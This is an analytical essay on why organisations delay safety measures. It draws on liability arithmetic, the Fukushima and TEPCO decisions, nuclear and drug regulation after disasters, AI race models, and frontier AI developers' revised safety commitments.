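Scientists were more likely to observe a halt on research when they could lose grants or publications for breaking it. An organisation deciding whether to pay for a safety measure also weighs what it could lose. Simple arithmetic shows when delaying the measure benefits the organisation but harms everyone else.

### The incentive as a formula

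Suppose a decision-maker counts only its own losses. A safety measure is then worth paying for if

s × Δp × L > c.

Here c is the cost of the measure and L is the total loss an accident would cause. Δp is how much the measure lowers the probability of an accident over the period the decision-maker cares about, and s is the share of the loss the decision-maker would bear. For society as a whole, s is 1.

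Take a measure that costs $100 million and lowers the probability of a $20 billion accident by 5 percentage points. Society avoids an expected loss of

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion,

which is ten times the cost. But an owner who would bear only 5% of the loss saves $50 million, half of what the measure costs. The owner would have to bear more than 10% of the loss before paying made sense.

Often the owner gains even more by postponing the measure than by rejecting it openly. Suppose the 5 points are spread evenly over 30 years, and the owner can earn 5% a year on its money. By waiting a year, it earns $5 million on the unspent $100 million. The extra year of risk costs society about $33 million but the owner only $1.7 million, so the owner comes out $3.3 million ahead. It can make the same calculation a year later.

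A shorter horizon reduces Δp. If managers look only five years ahead, perhaps because they expect to retire or change jobs, the measure lowers the probability by about 0.8 percentage points over that period. The measure then pays for itself only if the company bears at least 60% of the loss.

Limited liability reduces s. Shareholders can lose the money they put into a company, but they don't have to pay the rest of its debts. If the company in the example is worth $1 billion, the accident would bankrupt it, but its shareholders would bear only 5% of the loss. A company already close to bankruptcy has even less to lose.

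### A legal limit on liability

The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 to help start a nuclear power industry, reduces s further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to $165.9 million per reactor. The insurance and these payments total about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides how to deal with any damage above that. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

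If a single reactor caused $20 billion of damage to the public, its owner would contribute at most $165.9 million, or 0.83% of the loss. The measure in the example would save that owner an expected

0.05 × $165.9 million ≈ $8.3 million,

against a cost of $100 million. The owners of the other reactors would each pay as much as the one that had the accident.

Insurers could restore some of the incentive by charging careless owners more. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. Even if the measure eliminated that premium for 40 years, the owner would save only about $44 million.

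The 0.83% figure exaggerates the problem because it covers only harm to the public. The owner would also lose a valuable reactor and have to clean up the site. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for the cleanup, because it feared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that owners could not afford the work. For many owners, the risk of losing the plant is probably a stronger reason to be careful than the risk of being sued.

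Abolishing the limit would not raise s to 1 either, since most owners would go bankrupt long before paying $20 billion. Supporters of the Act argue that it guarantees victims some money quickly, and it makes owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Critics call it a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. No accident has yet led to claims large enough to reach the limit. Three Mile Island, which led to more claims than any other American accident, cost the insurers about $71 million.

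### What TEPCO knew before the tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off its outside electricity, and a tsunami more than 15 metres high then flooded the site. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. Without power, the staff could not cool the reactors, and three of them melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

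Engineers had designed the station for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that reached Japan from Chile in 1960. In 2002 TEPCO raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres after the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunamis, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. That July, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off the coast, including the stretch near Fukushima. In its method, the society had assumed that no major tsunami could start on that stretch.

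In spring 2008 TEPCO used the government's assumption to calculate how high a tsunami could be, and the result was up to 15.7 metres. Staff took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division. According to later accounts, they told him that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars, and take about four years. In July he decided to have the Society of Civil Engineers study the question before TEPCO built anything.

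TEPCO later called its calculation hypothetical, because there was no agreed model of how a tsunami would form off the Fukushima coast. It made its request to the engineers in June 2009. That month the tsunami expert Yukinobu Okamura told a government panel that it was unacceptable to ignore new evidence of a huge ninth-century tsunami in the region. TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand left by this tsunami and found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture. It explained its estimates to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

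### Would protection have paid?

In 2022 a Tokyo court put TEPCO's loss at 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, breaks this down into about 1.6 trillion yen for dismantling the reactors and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and other measures. That leaves about 7.1 trillion for compensating victims. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be limited to $47.8 billion.

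Assume that a sea wall would have cost 50 billion yen and worked perfectly. For society, it was worth building if it lowered the probability of the accident by more than

50 billion ÷ 13.32 trillion ≈ 0.4%

over the station's remaining life. Now assume that TEPCO's shareholders could lose at most 3 trillion yen before the company failed. For them, the wall was worth building only above

50 billion ÷ 3 trillion ≈ 1.7%.

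Between 0.4% and 1.7%, society would gain from the wall and the shareholders would lose.

TEPCO's work gives a rough idea of the true figure. According to *Lessons from Fukushima*, by the campaign group Greenpeace International, a TEPCO team estimated in 2007 that a tsunami of 6 metres or more had a 10% chance of occurring within 50 years, or about 4% within 20 years. A 6-metre wave could have disabled the pumps by the shore but would not have reached the reactor buildings. If roughly a tenth to two-fifths of such tsunamis were high enough to flood the buildings, the probability of flooding was in the range where society and the shareholders had opposite interests. Nobody knew the proportion in 2008, so the case for the wall was reasonable but less obvious than it looks now.

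The sea wall would also have come too late, since four years of work starting in mid-2008 would have ended in 2012. The stronger criticism is that TEPCO did not take cheaper steps while it waited for the study. Shareholders who sued the executives argued that emergency power on higher ground would have prevented the disaster, according to TerraDaily's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). If such steps had cost 5 billion yen and worked, they would have been worth the money to society if the probability of the disaster was at least about 0.04%, and to the shareholders if it was at least about 0.17%.

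TEPCO could also have afforded a sea wall. TEPCO (2008) expected to spend about 100 billion yen to protect its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa power station, which an earthquake had shut down the year before. But that shutdown was costing the company a great deal of money, so it had a financial reason to pay for the work.

Japanese law did not cap a nuclear operator's liability, so a cap like Price-Anderson's cannot explain the delay at Fukushima. But the government had to support TEPCO financially after the accident, and anyone who had expected that support would have had even less reason to spend money on preventing an accident.

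### The parliamentary commission

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "clearly 'manmade'" and said that when someone raised the risk of a tsunami, TEPCO "would only look at the risk to their own operations". The company asked whether the risk might force it to suspend reactors or weaken its position in lawsuits, and ignored the danger to the public, almost exactly as the decision-maker in the formula does.

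The commission's account also suggests that c was higher for TEPCO than the price of concrete. Once the company admitted that it needed a wall, opponents could ask a court to close the station until the wall was finished. By studying the question further, TEPCO kept the reactors running without admitting that need. The commission wrote that TEPCO resorted to "delaying tactics", such as lobbying and presenting alternative scientific studies.

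A strong regulator could have changed this calculation by ordering the work. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) knew from 2006 that a tsunami reaching the site could cut off all its power. It also knew that TEPCO had made no preparations for this, but gave no specific instructions. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry had come to control its regulator. In one case, NISA told operators that they didn't need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

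Yotaro Hatamura, who chaired a government inquiry separate from the commission's, objected to calling the accident man-made, according to Eco-Business' *Final report of government investigation panel on Fukushima accident released*.

### The court rulings of 2025

Prosecutors charged three former executives, including Muto, with negligence over the deaths of 44 people, most of them sick or elderly evacuees. A Tokyo court acquitted them in 2019, finding that they could not have foreseen such a tsunami (World Nuclear News, *Court clears three former Tepco executives*). On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro (The Japan Times, 2025). The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died by then.

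The civil case took longer to reach the same result. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO the full 13.32 trillion yen, having found the government's 2002 warning "scientifically credible" (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025). On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the order, holding that the data available to the executives had given them no sense of urgency. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, said that by this reasoning nobody could ever be liable, since earthquakes and tsunamis are still impossible to predict (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders planned to appeal.

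The rulings are good evidence that the executives did not know a disaster was coming, but weaker evidence that waiting was the right decision. A judge may reasonably find that a 1% chance of a flood over 20 years is too small to make an executive guilty of negligence, even if, on the assumptions above, the same chance would have made building the wall worthwhile for society.

They also show how little of the loss an individual can expect to bear. Even if the High Court had upheld the order, four retired men could not have paid $97 billion. The lawyer Yoichiro Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging (Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*). For now, Japanese courts have found these directors not liable.

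### What rivals add

TEPCO was not racing anyone to build reactors, but when organisations compete to be first, even one that would bear the whole loss from an accident can gain by neglecting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level k between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability k and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

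Suppose two teams know nobody's ability, not even their own, and both choose the same k. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth k × e to it, so it gains k × e × ε/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

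k × e/μ = 1/2, so k = μ/(2e).

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses k = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With n teams, k is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. These are the probabilities of disaster that the model's formulas give for several cases:

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
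| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. An exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

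Information about rivals is dangerous in this model because it lets teams know when a race is close. If all abilities are public and e is 1, the leading team's safety level equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses k = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it did not know how close its rival was, it would have less reason to cut safety so far. But making everything public is not always worse than letting each team know only its own ability, as the last row of the table shows.

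The percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The teams choose once, cannot make agreements, and face no customers, courts or regulators. Changing any of these conditions can change the result.

### When competition does not lower safety

Later models allow for some of these influences. In *To regulate or not* (2019), each team advances in steps and chooses at each one whether to take precautions, which cost money and slow it down. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar model in which others may find out that a team has skipped precautions, in which case its careful rival takes the whole market.

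Suppose the market is worth 100 at each step, precautions cost 10, and a team without them moves twice as fast. If both teams are careful, they split the market and each earns 50 − 10 = 40. If one team skips precautions, it takes two-thirds of the market, about 67, but earns nothing if it is found out. Leaving aside any prize for finishing first, skipping precautions earns less on average than the 40 from being careful once the chance of being found out exceeds 40%. An unsafe supplier could lose its earnings because customers leave or a court makes it pay.

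This protection depends on how much buyers know and care about safety. American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays in the 1970s, before the government banned CFCs in most of them. But Boeing's airline customers wanted a 737 that needed no simulator training, and competition for their orders worked against safety. A company can also keep a good reputation with its customers if most of the harm would fall on other people. Liability can make the company take that harm into account, but only up to the amount it can pay.

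A shared danger can also restrain rivals directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hit both. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms in the model to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals made things worse, but the teams in their model chose only once and could not respond to one another. Firms that compete repeatedly need to see what their rivals are doing before they can trust them to hold back.

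People sometimes race for reasons other than a liking for risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more money immediately, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all pushed people towards unsafe development. A laboratory game differs greatly from decision-making in a real organisation, but the result supports the idea that reducing competitive pressure can discourage unsafe development in ways that warnings about risk alone cannot.

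### When the decision-maker is simply wrong

The formula assumes that decision-makers know Δp. In practice they act on what they believe it to be, and they can be honestly mistaken. If an owner believes that the $100 million measure lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points instead of 5, the expected saving is

0.001 × $20 billion = $20 million,

even if the owner would bear the entire loss. Removing a liability cap would not persuade this owner to pay. An engineer, insurer or regulator with a better estimate might.

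TEPCO's executives may have made this kind of mistake. Experts disagreed about the 2002 warning, the search for old tsunami deposits was partly reassuring, and the courts accepted that the executives saw no urgency. But the Diet commission accused the company of stretching the evidence to suit itself. It said TEPCO used a probability calculation to argue that the danger was small, while objecting that such calculations were too uncertain to justify precautions.

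Self-interest and honest error are hard to separate because the first can cause the second. A manager who would have to find 50 billion yen has a reason to look for weaknesses in an alarming estimate, and may sincerely believe the ones he finds. A company can guard against this by encouraging staff to question its assumptions. The US National Research Council thought TEPCO's safety culture was not strong enough, according to International House of Japan (2026).

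Competition makes honest mistakes about risk more dangerous. If several competing teams estimate the same risk in good faith, some will underestimate it, and those teams will see the least reason to slow down. The team that finishes first is therefore more likely than the others to have underestimated the risk.

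## Do safety rules come only after disasters?

An independent regulator can stop a company that has honestly underestimated a risk, as well as one that expects others to bear the loss. But a government first has to give the regulator that power, and people who work in safety often say governments do so only after enough people have died.

Safety rules do not always follow disasters. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and NIH issued its recombinant DNA rules although the research had made nobody ill. Rules that followed a disaster are also easier to remember than the many that officials issue routinely. In drug and nuclear regulation, though, disasters have repeatedly led to the adoption of measures that had stalled or that nobody had thought urgent.

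### A poison that was legal to sell

In 1937 an American company could sell a new medicine without testing whether it was safe. That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the firm's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, although medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

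Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 71 adults and 34 children that autumn, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to work finding the rest. They and local officials recovered all but about 5.9 of the 240 gallons. If patients had drunk the whole batch and died at the same rate, the number of deaths would have been about

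105 × 240 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 4,300.

The FDA had the legal power to seize the medicine only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not, so the label was false.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The FDA credits the public outcry with getting it passed and strengthening its section on drugs. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, and companies now had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Massengill's owner said he could not have foreseen the deaths, and there is no sign that he knew of the danger. A few cheap animal tests would have revealed it, but the old law gave a firm in a hurry no reason to do them.

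### The approval that Frances Kelsey withheld

In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a student in 1937 she had helped study the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the evidence of safety was incomplete, and objected again each time the company resubmitted its application. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients and asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors. That November, German doctors linked thalidomide to severe malformations in babies, and Merrell withdrew its application in March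 1962.

Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trials that the law barely regulated.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused malformations, but she did not need to, because the 1938 law required the seller to prove that its drug was safe. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. Kelsey prevented a disaster, but she did so with a power that Congress had created after an earlier one.

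The near miss also led to new rules. Disasters tend to help whatever bill is already pending, and in October 1962 Congress passed one that had grown out of an investigation into drug prices. It ended the rule that approved drugs automatically after 60 days, tightened control of trials, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The last requirement had little to do with what had gone wrong with thalidomide.

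### Inspectors from rival power stations

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody directly, but the industry acted within weeks. Executives later told the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that they had realized in April and May that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. According to the congressional auditor GAO, a presidential commission then reported that meeting the regulations was not enough. By the end of the year, the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which remains one of the best-known examples of self-regulation.

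INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains how its inspections work. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and employees from rival companies' stations visits each power station. They watch maintenance, operations and simulator exercises, and compare what they see with standards that are often stricter than the law. At the end, they grade the station from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and privately tell the company's chief executive what to improve. The company commits to specific corrections, which the next team checks. INPO now also monitors operating data between visits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

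INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor. If a company ignores its advice, INPO's head can take the matter to the chief executive, then to the board, and finally suspend the company's membership. Suspension would make insurance harder to get. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies own together, reads INPO's reports to see whether a member is still insurable. By 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend anyone.

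The companies accept this because each could suffer for another's mistake. The political scientist Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this idea. An accident at one station could turn the public against all of them, and under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor owner would help pay for it. Good operation also makes money. INPO's Jeff Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

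In the early 1980s a typical American reactor produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% of the maximum, and most reactors had no automatic shutdowns in a year. INPO probably contributed to this improvement, but the figures are its own, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Other research has linked some of the later improvement to competition between electricity companies.

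Secrecy is the main weakness of the system. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom power station, also in Pennsylvania, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The public had no way of knowing about the decline. The station kept running until 31 March 1987, when it shut down because operators had repeatedly slept in the control room (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987)). INPO's president took the matter to the company's board the following year, and its two most senior executives soon left.

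The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also had failures. The 1996 report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the plant's owner postpone an inspection, and the agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced that decision.

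### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until after Swedish monitoring stations had detected the radiation. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of any nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders.

In May 1989 nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended peer inspection to other countries. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) counts WANO and the improvements to the remaining RBMK reactors among the accident's positive lessons. Governments took until June 1994 to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in 1996. Its members must keep their nuclear regulators effectively separate from bodies that promote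 nuclear power. They also report regularly on their own safety and question one another's reports, but a poor report carries no penalty.

The first of these agreements was reached the fastest and demanded the least of governments, since it only required them to share information. The last, the 1994 convention, required more and was easier to evade. Japan had joined it, yet in 2011 the country's nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

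### When a disaster leads to reform

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why some disasters change policy and others do not. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The 1975 accident at the Leningrad reactor does not meet the last condition. Soviet officials kept its causes to themselves, so nobody outside could demand a remedy. Climate change does not meet the definition either, because it is not sudden.

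Publicity is not enough, however. Birkland found that it also matters whether an organised group has a proposal ready. Scientists and engineers used earthquakes to argue for better preparation, but no comparable group did the same with hurricanes, which led mainly to spending on relief. Congress had been arguing about oil spill laws for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, and it passed one the next year. The drug bill of 1938 fits this pattern well.

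Birkland later warned that governments often produce reports and new rules to look as if they have learned something. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises and finds that the responses varied widely. After Fukushima, Germany quickly closed eight reactors and set a date for closing the rest, Japan replaced its regulator, and France kept its reactors and added emergency equipment. The same accident can evidently lead to very different policies, depending on what each country already wanted.

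The 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The US government broke up the agency that had both regulated offshore drilling and collected money from it, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. A presidential commission recommended that the oil industry set up its own version of INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission noted INPO had been in the nuclear industry's self-interest. Oil companies had less reason than nuclear companies to fear for their survival, because people could not easily stop buying oil.

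### Can a disaster cause too much caution?

A frightened public may also demand rules that do more harm than good. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 US drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines without making them noticeably better. Patients who die because a useful drug arrives late are much harder to identify than the victims of a bad one.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) makes a similar argument about Chernobyl. The preliminary paper estimates that the accident led countries to build fewer nuclear power stations and burn more fossil fuel, which caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.

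They first compared how fast the number of working reactors grew before and after 1986 in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year. Over 38 years this comes to

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing reactors,

nearly all of them in democracies. They then used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to see what happened to the air over the nearest city when a new nuclear station opened. Leaving out China, haze fell by about a fifth. They converted this into fine particles and then into life expectancy, and calculated that each station saved 816,058 years of life. Multiplying the two results gives

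389 × 816,058 ≈ 317 million years.

The first step is the weakest, because it has no control group. It attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl, although the price of oil also collapsed in 1986 and nuclear construction costs had been rising for years. Reactors take so long to build that those opening in the late 1980s mostly reflected decisions from the 1970s. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about 30 years after 1978. Yet the paper blames Chernobyl for a shortfall of 173 American reactors, almost twice the number the country had in 1985. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as just one factor.

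The two steps also appear to use different units. The 389 are reactors, but the saving is for a whole power station, which often has several. If stations average two reactors, the total would halve to about 159 million years. But adjusting the first step for national income or long-term trends would at least double the number of missing reactors. The result therefore depends heavily on choices that the data do not determine.

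Makarin and colleagues say that their figure "should not be interpreted literally". They could not subtract the harm from possible accidents at the reactors that were never built, and their pollution data begin 15 years after Chernobyl. Their claim that slower nuclear construction meant dirtier air is much more likely to be right than the figure. They also cite a study of Germany's closure of about half its reactors after Fukushima, which estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution. That study is more convincing because the reactors were already running, so its estimate doesn't depend on guessing whether they would have been built.

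Caution about new reactors may also have made the old ones more dangerous, because democracies kept them running longer and the paper's analysis of past incidents suggests that the risk rises with age. Designers calculate that modern reactors are far less likely to melt down than those of the 1970s, but their calculations deserve some scepticism, as NASA's did. The paper gives a rate for older designs of one damaged core in 100,000 reactor-years, but the world has had five major meltdowns, counting three at Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years.

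Fear was only part of the reason for the caution. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40%, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the accident, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make more speeches against nuclear power. Birkland's point about groups with a proposal ready applies here too, because a disaster helps people who want to sell coal as well as those who want safer reactors.

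### How rules loosen again

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months of receiving them. He wants the United States to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050. In June he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners. By April 2026 the NRC was moving resources from oversight to licensing and planned fewer inspections of existing power stations, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

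The order also told the NRC to reconsider how it treats small doses of radiation. Regulators assume that any dose adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size, which they call the linear no-threshold model. Suppose that a dose of 1,000 units adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying from cancer. If a million people each receive one unit, the model predicts

1,000,000 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 50 deaths.

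If small doses are harmless, the true number is zero. Counting cancer deaths cannot settle this, because roughly 200,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway. Because of this uncertainty, regulators also require companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the legal limit. The administration says the model lacks a sound scientific basis and makes nuclear power needlessly expensive.

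In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has a well-tested replacement for these principles. They blame pressure from AI companies, which want electricity for their data centres and have invested in reactor developers. They also point out that the companies want an extra 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

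This is a strong objection to the claim that AI makes faster licensing urgent, since almost no reactor licensed now could help by 2028. It is a weaker objection to faster licensing in general. In 2024 Congress had already told the NRC, with support from both parties, to work more efficiently, and a slow decision can mean burning more gas or coal in the meantime. Demand for electricity is a good reason to hire more reviewers and drop pointless steps, but it doesn't affect how much radiation harms people, so a change to the dose rules needs evidence about radiation.

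Fading memory may have made the changes easier, but this is hard to prove. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019, and in 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft with electricity. That could mean people have forgotten the 1979 accident, or have noticed how rarely American reactors have hurt anyone since.

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does." But many companies now developing reactors are not part of that system. The Energy Department runs a pilot programme that aimed to have new reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. Of the nine companies in it in April, only one belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

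Some of the others said they might join later, and most developers are years away from selling electricity. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Insurers may eventually push developers to join, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Until then, a new company could face lighter government inspection without the private inspection meant to make up for it.

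## Have AI developers put safety behind competition?

The AI companies that want electricity from new reactors face far less supervision than the reactors' owners do. The most important are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies train the most capable general-purpose models. Most of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from documents the companies chose to publish, so outsiders know more about what the companies did than about what they considered and rejected.

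### Promises before 2026

In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA, and drew up 23 principles for AI. One was that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the principles, which included no deadlines, inspections or penalties.

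That year OpenAI's policy adviser, Page Hedley, outlined how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert an arms race. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog post by Scott Alexander (2026), quotes a New Yorker article in which Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of a conversation nine years earlier, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI makes decisions.

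In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the Asilomar principles, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but none of the main developers agreed to pause. The letter also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused, and no government did. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The letter asked competing companies to stop work on their main product, whereas the biologists of 1974 had given up a few experiments that were not yet commercial.

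Insiders made the first detailed complaints in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, also left over safety and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million in shares. Their warnings are more valuable than recollections because both men objected two years before the incidents of 2026, though Leike had also been competing with other teams for computing power.

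### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as the more careful company. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures were not good enough for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

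The company publicly argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the binding rules it had hoped for had not arrived because the US government had come to put competitiveness first.

This revision counts against Anthropic under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed, because the company's stated reason was what competitors would do rather than a new finding about safety. OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

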